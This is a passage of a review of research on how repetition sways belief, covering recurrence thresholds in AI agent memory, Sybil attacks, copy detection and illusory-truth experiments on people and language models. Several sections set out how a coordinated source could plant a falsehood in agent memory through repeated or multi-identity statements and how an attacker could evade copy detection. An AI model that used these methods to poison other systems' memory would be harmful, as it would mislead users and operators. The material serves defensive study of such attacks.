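So far the engineer has known something about her sources, but a person or a system may know only that a claim is familiar. Repetition raises a statement's processing fluency, the ease with which a mind takes it in, and experiments on people have measured how far this ease makes statements seem true. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue that familiarity can still be a rational ground for belief.

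Their answer also uses Bayes' theorem. If meeting a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false, then among the statements a person has met before, the probability that a fluent one is true equals the share that are true. If that share is above one half, trusting fluent statements beats guessing. If it is 90%, a person who accepted every fluent statement would be right 90% of the time.

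They give reasons to expect a high share. People mostly try to say what they believe. Errors also vary. The present height of the Great Pyramid has one correct figure and any number of wrong ones, so the correct figure should come up more often than any particular wrong one, unless one falsehood becomes established.

The defence is sound under its condition, but it doesn't justify a recurrence threshold. If 90% of the statements a reader meets are true, the false 10% are just as familiar, so familiarity can't identify them. The model also assumes that two exposures produce no more fluency than one. It therefore gives a reason to trust familiar claims over new ones, but not to trust a claim met five times over one met once. Justifying a count requires a further premise, such as that true claims recur more often than false ones in the material being read. The scattering of errors supports that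 premise for figures and names, but less so for the backup claim, which can be wrong in only one way.

A calculation by one of their reviewers shows that the result depends heavily on which statements are counted. Suppose we count all possible statements, not only those already encountered, and that one in 1,000 is true. Suppose also that a third of the true statements are fluent, but only one in 1,000 of the false ones is. Fluency then raises the probability of truth from 0.1% to about 25%, so a fluent statement is still probably false. For an AI system, the result depends on what gets into the text it learns from or the store it reads. The owner's documents may well meet the condition, but a stream of pages that anyone can write to may not.

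### What a fixed threshold filters out

A threshold of three or five repetitions guards against stray mistakes, but some can still get through when many errors are possible. Suppose a false claim, such as that the server deletes its backups, arises by chance in 5% of observations, independently each time. It has about a 7.5% chance of appearing at least three times in 20 observations, and so of passing a threshold of three. An agent exposed to 40 such possible errors would promote about three of them on average.

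A fixed threshold of three appearances gives less protection as the history grows. The same error reaches it in about 46% of runs of 50 observations, 88% of runs of 100, and almost all runs of 200. The claim is no better supported in the longer runs. About 95 observations in a typical run of 100 contradict it, but the threshold doesn't take them into account.

Setting the threshold as a proportion avoids this problem. Three appearances in 20 observations is 15%, and requiring 15% of 100 observations would let the error through in only about one run in 7,000. But the system then has to know how many observations could have produced the claim. That total should include a weekly check of the backup folder but not a conversation about holiday plans. If the system counted every exchange, true claims about rarely discussed subjects could never qualify. A cruder remedy is to count only over a recent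 period, which keeps the history short but discards older evidence.

Raising the fixed count also has a drawback. We can compare the chance error with a true claim that appears in 20% of observations, and with a claim that a coordinated source (one party, or several acting together) repeats to get it accepted.

| | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error promoted within 20 observations | 7.5% | 0.26% |
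| True claim promoted within 20 observations | 79% | 37% |
| Statements a coordinated source has to make | 3 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from three statements to five makes the chance error about thirty times less likely to get through, but it also blocks more than half of the true claims that would have passed at three. The coordinated source only has to make two more statements. If one statement takes effort c, then k statements take kc, and c may be close to zero if a program writes them. As the threshold rises, the probability that independent mistakes coincide falls roughly exponentially, while the effort needed to arrange matching statements rises only linearly. A recurrence threshold is therefore a reasonable filter for noise over a short history but a poor defence against anyone who knows about it.

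### Many names, one source

If we count sources instead of statements, one person who says a thing five times counts once, but a coordinated source can get around this by appearing under five names. Douceur analysed this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer systems, in which computers work together without a central server. These systems guard against faulty or hostile machines through redundancy, for example by giving the same task to several machines. If one machine can present many identities, it may be doing all the supposedly separate work.

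Douceur showed that without a logically central authority to vouch for identities, a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, is always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. Making each identity more expensive helps, but the total cost rises only in proportion to the number of identities. If a new account costs a and a statement costs c, then k apparent sources cost k(a + c).

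A trusted authority can do better by giving each participant exactly one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes this as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but also as costly. The authority has to verify that each applicant is a distinct entity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check, and it has to find and revoke lost or stolen certificates.

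How serious this is for AI memory depends on where the claims come from. A company that runs its own agents is already their central authority, so it can issue each one an identity and refuse notes from anyone else. It can't do that for web pages, reviews or forum accounts. Even perfect certification would not help with the handover note, because the five agents that copied it were genuine.

### Finding copies by their mistakes

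If the lineage is missing, the contents of the reports may still reveal copying. A teacher has much more reason to suspect two students of copying when they make the same unusual mistakes than when they give the same correct answers. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned this idea into DEPEN, an algorithm for combining databases or websites that disagree.

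Suppose two sources each fill in a table of facts about many servers. Each is right 80% of the time when it works alone, and its errors are spread evenly over ten possible wrong values. One hypothesis is that the sources are independent, and the other is that the second copies 80% of its entries from the first.

| What the two entries show | Probability if independent | Probability if copying | Ratio |
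|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

The middle row shows why shared errors are so informative. Two independent sources are both wrong about 4% of the time, and when they are, they make the same mistake only one time in ten. A copier reproduces the original's errors along with everything else. One shared error is therefore 40-to-1 evidence of copying, about as much as 20 shared correct answers provide. Each disagreement is 5-to-1 evidence against copying.

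The algorithm needs the true values to recognise errors, but it cannot find the true values without identifying which sources copied. It begins with a provisional vote on each item and uses the results to estimate which sources depend on which. It then votes again, giving less weight to entries that a source probably copied, and repeats the process until the answers stop changing.

Suppose three agents record that the server deletes its backups and two record that it doesn't. A plain vote favors the three. But if those three also made the same strange mistakes about other servers, DEPEN may classify two of them as having copied most of what they wrote. At the 80% copying rate, each copied note counts for at most a fifth of a vote. The three notes together are worth no more than 1.4 votes, which is less than the two votes from the independent agents.

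In its basic form, the method assumes that each item has exactly one true value, that all sources are equally accurate, and that wrong answers are spread evenly over many possibilities. It also assumes that a source's independent entries on different items are unrelated, that copying between one pair of sources is unrelated to copying between another, and that no sources copy from each other in a circle. Dong and colleagues relax some of these assumptions in extended versions, for instance by estimating each source's accuracy.

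Agents' notes don't fully fit these assumptions. If a question has only a yes and a no, independent errors all give the same wrong answer, so with the numbers above a shared error is only about 4-to-1 evidence of copying instead of 40 to 1. A popular misconception weakens the evidence in the same way on questions with many possible answers. The method also needs sources that overlap on many items, so it can judge five notes about one server's backups only by what the same agents wrote about other things.

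Agents that run the same model may make the same mistakes without having read each other's notes, and DEPEN could wrongly flag them as copiers. Weighting their votes as if they had copied would still be about right, because on Barnett's account predictable agreement counts as one opinion, whatever its cause.

A careful attacker is harder to deal with. The attacker can use five false identities to enter correct values from public records on almost everything, agree on a single planted falsehood, and deliberately disagree about minor details. Three such disagreements are 125-to-1 evidence against copying, which outweighs the 40-to-1 evidence for copying that one shared error provides. DEPEN was designed for sources that copy carelessly, and comparative trials are needed to determine how well it performs on agents' memory.

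## Experiments on people: the illusory truth effect

People give some weight to a blind copy of a claim, although under probability theory it should have none. They tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, even when that gave them no reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. They usually study it with trivia because they can control how often each person sees a statement and keep everything else about it the same.

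### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 statements and asked them to rate how confident they were that each was true or false. The statements were plausible but obscure, on topics ranging from politics to sports and the arts. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest of all metals. A false one was that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials (it is a rodent). The participants gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and the others only once.

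Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change. Each session added an occurrence of the repeated statements but no new source or independent observation. The researchers would have repeated a statement whether or not it was true, so the repetition had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed the ratings.

Most later experiments are shorter. In an exposure phase, participants read statements and do something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. In a test phase, minutes or weeks later, they judge whether those statements and some new ones are true. Researchers can then compare repeated statements with new ones, or compare a person's first and second ratings of the same statement. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies in *The truth about the truth* and found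 an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations with the first method and about 0.4 with the second.

In a newer meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) give a lower estimate. They combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants, using only comparisons of repeated with new statements. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some studies with weak or null results were never published. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. They left out studies that showed a statement more than once before the test, so the estimate is for a single earlier exposure.

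Rewording doesn't seem to remove the effect. The 16 results with paraphrased statements had an average effect of 0.63, against 0.36 for word-for-word repetition, although the difference was not statistically reliable. An agent's five differently worded summaries of the web page might therefore persuade a human reader of the notes as much as five exact copies would.

The share of true statements in an experiment made no difference either. Reber and Unkelbach's defence of familiarity as a guide to truth depends on most of the statements a person meets being true. But participants showed no sign of trusting repetition less when that share was low, though many had little way of knowing what it was.

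### How much each repetition adds

Almost all of these studies used three repetitions or fewer. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, went up to 9 in one experiment and 27 in another. Participants first rated how interesting they found a long series of trivia statements, some of which kept returning. A week later they rated the truth of these and some new statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The average ratings were:

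| Earlier exposures | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure added 0.62 points. The next eight added a total of 0.52, or about 0.07 each, and the eighteen after that added a total of 0.09.

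Hassan and Barber found that a logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line in both experiments. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of exposures adds about the same amount. The curve has no ceiling, so in principle people would believe a claim more each time they saw it. But the ratings seem to level off faster than the curve predicts. If the rise between one and nine exposures had continued logarithmically, ratings would have risen by about 0.33 points between nine and 27 exposures, well above the observed 0.09.

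These ratings match neither of the patterns expected from probability theory. Blind copies, including the first, should add nothing, while each independent report should multiply the odds by the same amount. People treated the first copy as evidence, and later copies raised their ratings by less and less. This also differs from a recurrence threshold such as RecMem's, since the largest gain came from the first exposure. RecMem cites human memory in support of waiting for recurrence. These experiments don't support that idea, although a truth rating measures something different from storage. The shrinking gains are closer to how Titans learns.

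The experiments are a limited guide to persistent falsehoods. All the statements were true because the researchers did not want to misinform anyone, although other studies find similar effects for true and false trivia. Participants made up to 443 ratings in the first session, which took about an hour, and Hassan and Barber suggest that bored, inattentive readers may show a larger effect than usual.

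Nobody in these experiments seemed to be pushing a claim, either. Koch and Zerback (2013) wrote a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit system said one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Their analysis suggests that repetition raised belief in the claim but also lowered it, because readers saw the repetition as an attempt to persuade them and trusted the speaker less. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025), however, reports from four preregistered experiments that repetition can make a source more credible. The outcome may depend on whether the audience notices that the speaker is being insistent. Someone reading five notes from five sessions might not realise that they all came from one persistent user.

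### Does knowing better help?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made people more likely to accept a falsehood even when they knew the correct answer. Early researchers had assumed that repetition would sway people only when they didn't know the answer. The study used statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. The researchers used earlier surveys to estimate which facts people knew, and also quizzed the participants afterwards.

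The researchers then compared two models of how people reach a judgment. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that processing fluency leads the person to answer "true", and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither happens. If people consult their knowledge first, they call a false statement true with probability

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F)G]

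If fluency comes first, the probability is

F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose that K is 0.8 and G is 0.5, and that repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. The models then predict these shares of "true" answers:

| | New statement | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| False statement | 10% | 12% | 28% |

The two models make the same prediction for true statements and differ only for false ones. They also predict different amounts of harm from repetition. If knowledge comes first, repetition makes people slightly more willing to say "true", but they distinguish truth from falsehood as well as before: the gap between how often they call true and false statements "true" stays at 80 percentage points. If fluency comes first, the gap shrinks to 64 points. The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better, which suggested that people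 sometimes ignore what they know.

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, dispute this. They point out that the 2015 survey criterion counted a falsehood as known if as few as 60% of people had answered correctly. They also argue that true statements are easier to check because they match what is in memory, while a person has to notice that a false statement conflicts with it. When they allowed K to be lower for false statements, the two models explained seven earlier data sets about equally well.

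They then ran an experiment with 198 people that included falsehoods almost anyone would reject. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results and the fluency-first model did not.

The second experiment's results were less clear. Some participants read hints before judging statements. For example, they read that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not before judging whether a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. The hints made their answers much more accurate but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better than its rival, but both fitted poorly.

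In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) varied the proportion of true statements in the test in three more experiments. Their results favour the view that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false, but they could not reject the alternative if knowledge works differently for true and false statements, as Shechter and Klauer propose. The order of the two processes therefore remains unsettled. Knowledge can weaken the effect but does not reliably remove it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* extends the finding to a subject on which many people already have firm opinions.

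The effect of repetition is harder to detect for absurd statements. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, used a simulation and a preregistered experiment to argue that repetition affects belief at every level of plausibility. Suppose repetition makes every statement feel truer by the same small amount, and people answer "true" when this feeling passes a certain point. If half of them accept an ambiguous statement when it is new, a boost of 0.3 standard deviations raises the share to 62%. If 2% accept an absurd statement when it is new, the same boost raises the share only to about 4%, so the effect looks much smaller even though the underlying change is the same.

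*Modeling the Link between the Plausibility of Statements and the Illusory Truth Effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2024) tested this explanation on data from two earlier studies. The results differed between the studies, but Aktepe and Heck concluded that a constant boost of this kind may explain the pattern. It might also explain some of the difference between plausible and implausible falsehoods in Shechter and Klauer's experiment. In practice, a falsehood that 4% of people accept is still much less of a problem than one that 62% accept.

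### Checking at first sight

Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first see it does more to reduce the effect. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, gave participants claims about invented brands. In one experiment, 527 participants only read the claims at first, and later rated the repeated ones as truer than new ones. In the other, participants judged the truth of each claim when they first read it, and the effect disappeared.

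Bell and colleagues also varied the sources given for the claims. In one group, 60% of the claims were labeled as advertising and 20% as scientific studies, and in the other these shares were reversed. This made no difference to the effect in either experiment, so people relied on repetition just as much when most of the claims they had read were labeled as advertising.

In Ye and colleagues' pooled analysis, the effect was 0.42 when the first task had nothing to do with truth but only 0.10 when people judged truth at the start. They report that this benefit of early checking seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, but when particular statements were marked as false, people on average rated them as less true than new ones. Telling people afterwards that a statement was false, or that its source was unreliable, seemed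 to work better than attaching a simple label, although few studies have compared these methods.

A system that consolidates claims could apply the same idea by checking each claim when it arrives and storing the result with the claim. The human experiments give some reason to prefer this over telling the system to be cautious about old notes in general, but they don't show that it would work in a system whose memory works differently from a person's.

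### Why repetition has this effect

The most common explanation, fluency, is that people have learned that statements they can process easily tend to be true. Even without repetition, people rate statements in an easy-to-read font as truer, although experiments that vary visual contrast have had mixed results. A second explanation, familiarity, is that people recognise the statement and infer that someone has asserted it before.

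A third explanation is the referential theory, which Rom and Unkelbach (2017) tested in six experiments in *A Referential Theory of the Truth Effect*. According to this theory, a statement seems true when the things it refers to are already in memory and coherently connected. Reading that the capybara is the largest marsupial creates or strengthens a link between capybaras and marsupials, and that link makes the statement seem more true the next time the person reads it.

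Unkelbach (2007) tested whether people always treat fluency as a sign that a statement is true. He trained people on statements where the ones that were easy to process tended to be false. Afterwards, they were more likely to judge repeated statements false. This result is hard to explain if reading a statement simply makes people believe it. It suggests that people use ease as a cue to whether a statement is true, and that experience can change how they interpret it. The result doesn't rule out familiarity as the cue, because people could learn to distrust familiar statements in the same way.

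Contradictions can test fluency against the referential theory. If someone has read that the capybara is the largest marsupial, the sentence "the capybara is not the largest marsupial" should also be easier to process, because it mentions the same things. Fluency alone would therefore make it seem truer. Under the referential theory, it should seem less true, because it conflicts with the link that the first sentence created. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind by Unkelbach and Rom. People responded faster to contradictions of earlier statements than to new statements, but rated the contradictions less true.

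That result favours the referential theory, but Mikell and Powell point out that nobody had warned the participants that the first statements might be false. The participants may have assumed that the researchers were giving them facts, in which case it would have been reasonable to reject the contradictions.

More than one process probably produces the effect. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used response times to separate the stages of a judgment. People read repeated items faster and were more inclined to answer "true" from the start. When the analysis included reading time, it showed that they also gathered evidence for "true" more quickly. Fluency explains why an easy font can make a statement seem truer, and stored links explain why repeating a statement can make its contradiction seem less true, so neither seems sufficient alone.

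### One voice heard as many

Most of these experiments don't attribute the repeated statements to any particular source, so the results don't show whether people distinguish a claim made by several sources from one repeated by a single source. Two other lines of research address this question more directly.

Weaver, Garcia, Schwarz and Miller (2007) asked people to estimate how common an opinion was within a group. Some participants read the opinion once from one member, some read it three times from the same member, and others read it from three different members. Participants thought the opinion was most widespread when three members stated it, but they also thought it was more widespread when one member repeated it than when one member stated it once. Repetition had this effect even when participants knew that a single person was speaking. Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to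 how easily the opinion came to mind. Participants estimated the opinion's popularity rather than its truth, but people often treat a common opinion as more credible.

To study how people use agreement as evidence, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had participants read several news articles that mostly reached the same conclusion. The agreeing articles drew on different primary sources in the true-consensus condition and all relied on the same one in the false-consensus condition. Participants were about equally confident in the conclusion in both conditions, even immediately after saying that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

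Equal confidence is less clearly a mistake than it first appears. Four independent reports do deserve far more confidence than one report and three blind copies, as in the backup example, but journalists who share a source don't necessarily copy it blindly. All four may have examined the source and found it reliable, in which case their agreement adds some evidence, as Goldman's analysis allows. Participants may also have suspected that the supposedly separate sources relied on the same underlying data.

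Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tested the second possibility. They found the same illusion of consensus when the relationship between the primary sources was ambiguous, but when they made it clear that the sources had worked independently, people were more confident in a true consensus than in a false one. Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018) also found that people account for several ways informants can share information, broadly in line with a Bayesian model.

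People can evidently give less weight to reports that share a source, but only if they know how the reports are related. An engineer who reads five notes about Friday's backups may be able to allow for copying, but she can't if the store has lost the record of where each note came from.

### From ratings to beliefs

Higher truth ratings don't necessarily mean lasting convictions. Most participants have no stake in facts such as how heavy lithium is, and few experiments follow them for long. About three-quarters of the results in Ye and colleagues' analysis came from tests within a day of the first exposure. The effect still averaged 0.25 standard deviations in tests more than a week later, but an agent might keep a note for much longer than these experiments lasted.

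Mikell and Powell tested for belief by looking at the conclusions people draw. Someone who believes that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 should also believe that it continued during both world wars, and reject statements that say otherwise. In three preregistered experiments with 1,020 people, exposure to a statement raised ratings of statements it supported and lowered ratings of statements it contradicted. A general feeling of fluency or familiarity would not explain the lower ratings.

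The third experiment used the strictest precautions, including repeated reminders that the statements might be false. The effect was small, and its uncertainty interval only just excluded zero. When the researchers simplified the responses to "true" and "false", the interval included zero. These results suggest that a passing encounter with a statement can somewhat influence what people believe, but not that it usually produces a firm belief. The experiments asked only for ratings, so they don't show whether anyone would act on the statements.

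A language model might also rate repeated claims as truer, but not necessarily through the same mechanism as people. Repeating a sentence in training or in a prompt does not require a feeling of ease or recognition. Building on the human experiments, researchers could test whether practice with repeated falsehoods makes a model distrust repetition, and whether repeating a claim makes the model rate its contradictions as less likely. Even if the model's answers matched people's, the internal processes could still differ.

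## Prompt experiments: showing a model the same claim several times

Repeating a claim in a prompt can change a language model's response even though the model's weights stay fixed. The model works out each word from the whole context, and five copies of a claim take up more of that context than one. Experimenters can test the effect by varying the number of copies, keeping everything else the same, and asking the model how true the claim is.

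### Truth ratings

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) adapted the standard illusory-truth experiment for text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", and simulated 1,000 participants. Each simulated participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful), then rated a second set of 32, half of which had appeared in the first. The researchers gave 1,000 people the same task.

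They described the effect of an earlier appearance with a straight line. If r is a statement's average rating when new and r′ is its average after an earlier appearance, on a scale from 1 to 6, then

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

The offset is the boost for a statement in the middle of the scale, and the tilt is how much the boost changes with the statement's starting rating. For truth ratings, the model had an offset of 0.54 and a tilt of −0.18, while people had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15. By this formula, the model's rating of a doubtful statement would rise from 2 to about 2.8, and its rating of a credible one from 5 to only about 5.3.

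Repetition did not reliably change ratings of interest, importance or sentiment, for the model or for people. Truth ratings also didn't rise when the first task had been to rate truth. This fits the other evidence that checking a claim at first sight protects people from the effect of repetition, but the model may have just repeated its earlier ratings, which were listed in its second prompt.

Newer models differ greatly from one another. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, put the same 100 statements into a simulated social media feed. They told a model to act as a user and showed it five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and 15 others appeared once. The model could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. Then, in the same context, it rated the repeated statement and three it had not seen, each from 1 to 7.

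The researchers ran this for every statement with ten sets of surrounding posts, three times each, on four rating scales. They tested four models, three of them at two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words), and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher each model rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Scale | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
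|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | no reliable change |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | no reliable change |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |

The last three scales test a rival explanation. People tend to like things more once they have encountered them, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. A model might similarly give familiar statements higher numbers whatever the question. If repetition specifically makes a statement more credible, its truth rating should rise more than the others. Gemma's did. Qwen's importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings, so Bouleimen and colleagues classify its response as mere exposure. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell.

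The distinction helps explain the effect, but Qwen's truth ratings still rose as much as Gemma's, so a memory system that stored whatever its model rated above 5 for truth would be vulnerable to repetition with either model. The least credible statements also gained the most. On the researchers' fitted line for Gemma, a statement that would otherwise score 2 gains about 1.6 points, and one that would otherwise score 6 gains about 0.1.

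The experiment compares five appearances with none, so it can't show whether the later appearances had any effect beyond the first. The model's own comments also stayed in the context, so if it had reshared a post several times, a high rating may partly reflect consistency with what it had already written.

The 336,000 ratings also provide less evidence than that many independent ratings would, because the three runs of each set-up gave almost identical results and temperature made no difference. The surrounding posts and the statement itself each accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues chose four small models because they run quickly enough for simulations with many agents, so GPT-5-nano's resistance is weak evidence about the larger models that companies use for harder work.

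### Repetition and new arguments

Larger models do change their answers as their context fills up, though the added text usually contains more than repetition. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and on requests that might be unsafe to answer. Each model then debated another for ten rounds and answered again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 27.2%.

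The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, and GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after the debates. If belief means asserting a claim and acting on it, this is closer to a change in belief than a changed rating alone would be.

These results don't contradict the finding for GPT-5-nano. Besides the difference in size, each round of a debate can bring a new argument, and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. Many of the questions were moral ones without an agreed answer, so changing an answer isn't necessarily an error. To isolate repetition, an experimenter would need a condition in which the opponent made its first argument ten times.

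Reading had a smaller effect. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions, compared with 10.8% after its own web research, which tended to leave only short excerpts and summaries in the context. Geng and colleagues then masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to a question. This did not consistently reduce the shifts, so they attribute the shifts to the text's overall framing. A long political book restates its outlook many times in different words, so this looser repetition may contribute, but the experiment did not vary it.

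### More passages or better sources

Many AI systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and putting the passages they find into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The passages often disagree, and the model may then follow either the claim that the most passages support or the one with the best source.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open-weight models. They used fictional people, buildings and organisations from an existing dataset so that the models could not know about them from training. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and attributed each table to a made-up source. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

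The researchers then strengthened the social media side against a government agency in three ways. The last column shows the average shift in the models' preference after each change, in percentage points of answer probability.

| What the prompt showed for the social media claim | Tables | Named sources | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table credited to two users | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, credited to one user | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |
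| The same table twice, credited to two users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |

A second copy of the same user's table moved the models by about 28 to 30 points, while a second source moved them by only about 4 to 6. The second source should have mattered more, because another user might have new information and a repeated table adds none. Repeating the table was enough to reverse the models' usual preference for the government source.

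Even dividing a text into more records can increase its influence on a model's answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words from a single document, in the same order, as either one record or four. Across four small models and two sets of questions, splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, splitting the text had a larger effect than lengthening a single record from 40 words to 160.

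Conversely, merging four passages from four separate sources into one record cut their influence by 9 to 32 points. An agent that combines five notes about Friday's backups into one may therefore correct for copying if the notes share an origin, but if five agents each checked the server, the combined note carries less weight than it should.

The effect persists when the repeated passage is reworded, and rewording may strengthen it. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected web documents on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and gave models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer. Some sets contained distinct documents, and others contained paraphrases of a single one. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 62.9% of questions with distinct documents and 69.8% with paraphrases. The other three models also changed their answers more often with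 paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points. With only one or two documents, however, distinct evidence changed Llama's answer more often.

Some of the paraphrases' advantage may come from their style. A language model wrote them, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured text written by language models. The distinct documents were ordinary web text, most of it offering weak evidence. The advantage also shrank, at least for Llama, when the prompt began with one document on each side. In some of the smaller models, paraphrases still had more effect than distinct documents.

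Naphade also reports that models agreed with the majority of the documents on 68% to 73% of questions. The documents may have caused little of this agreement, at least for Llama, whose average probability of answering "yes" barely moved when it received them, from 0.681 to 0.688. Llama may often have held the majority view already, since it learned from the same web. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed little, but the request came only after the model had given a first answer, so the test is weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

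When nothing in the prompt contradicts a claim, extra copies seem to have much less effect. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked small models about fictional events and gave them up to five supporting documents. Neither exact copies nor paraphrases significantly improved the answers. Documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post about the same event, improved correctness by 17% to 47%. This experiment measured whether a model could find an answer, not whether it would choose that answer over a competing one. Copies may matter mainly when the claim conflicts with another passage or with what the model learned in training.

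Models also do poorly at weighing sources by their reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a particular news outlet had given a different figure, and asked again. The models moved further toward a reliable outlet's figure hardly more often than chance would predict. An outlet's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were weak. Newer and larger models were better at resisting figures that took them further from the truth, but no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

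This is compatible with the preference for government sources that Schuster and colleagues found. A model may respond to an obvious difference between kinds of source, such as a government agency and an anonymous account, and still not distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one.

An obvious remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. *ConflictScore* (2026), for instance, prompts a model to consider the credibility of sources and to put accuracy above agreement with the majority. Schuster and colleagues explicitly instructed models not to let repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences.

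Training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-3-4b, to give the same answers with a repeated table as without one, and added a prompt about credibility. In one comparison, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% while keeping 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources. The models in these tests had to choose between two answers about invented facts, so it is uncertain how well the remedy would work on real documents.

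### Five agents reading one feed

Repetition can also arise inside a system when several agents read the same material and reach the same conclusion. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built misleading social media feeds from individually accurate posts, using 1,090 rumours from six real news events. The choice and order of the posts suggested the rumour, though no post stated it as an established fact.

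One feed about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death. Agents concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not establish the order of the deaths. Each agent wrote a report on the feed without knowing which rumour the researchers had in mind, and then judged whether the feed supported that rumour. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours.

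The researchers tried two ways of catching the errors. In the first, the system accepted a rumour only if at least three of five agents did. The acceptance rate still ranged from 59.6% to 75.0%, depending on the group of models. In the second, another language model judged the rumour after reading the original feed and all five reports. Its acceptance rate ranged from 57.7% to 69.5%.

Hu and colleagues point out that agreement between the agents could look like independent confirmation even though every report came from the same feed. If each agent independently had a 70% chance of accepting each rumour, a majority of five would accept about 84% of them. The observed rates were lower and close to those of single agents, which suggests that the agents tended to fall for the same rumours. Independent votes would have made the majority wrong more often, because each agent was more likely to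 be wrong than right.

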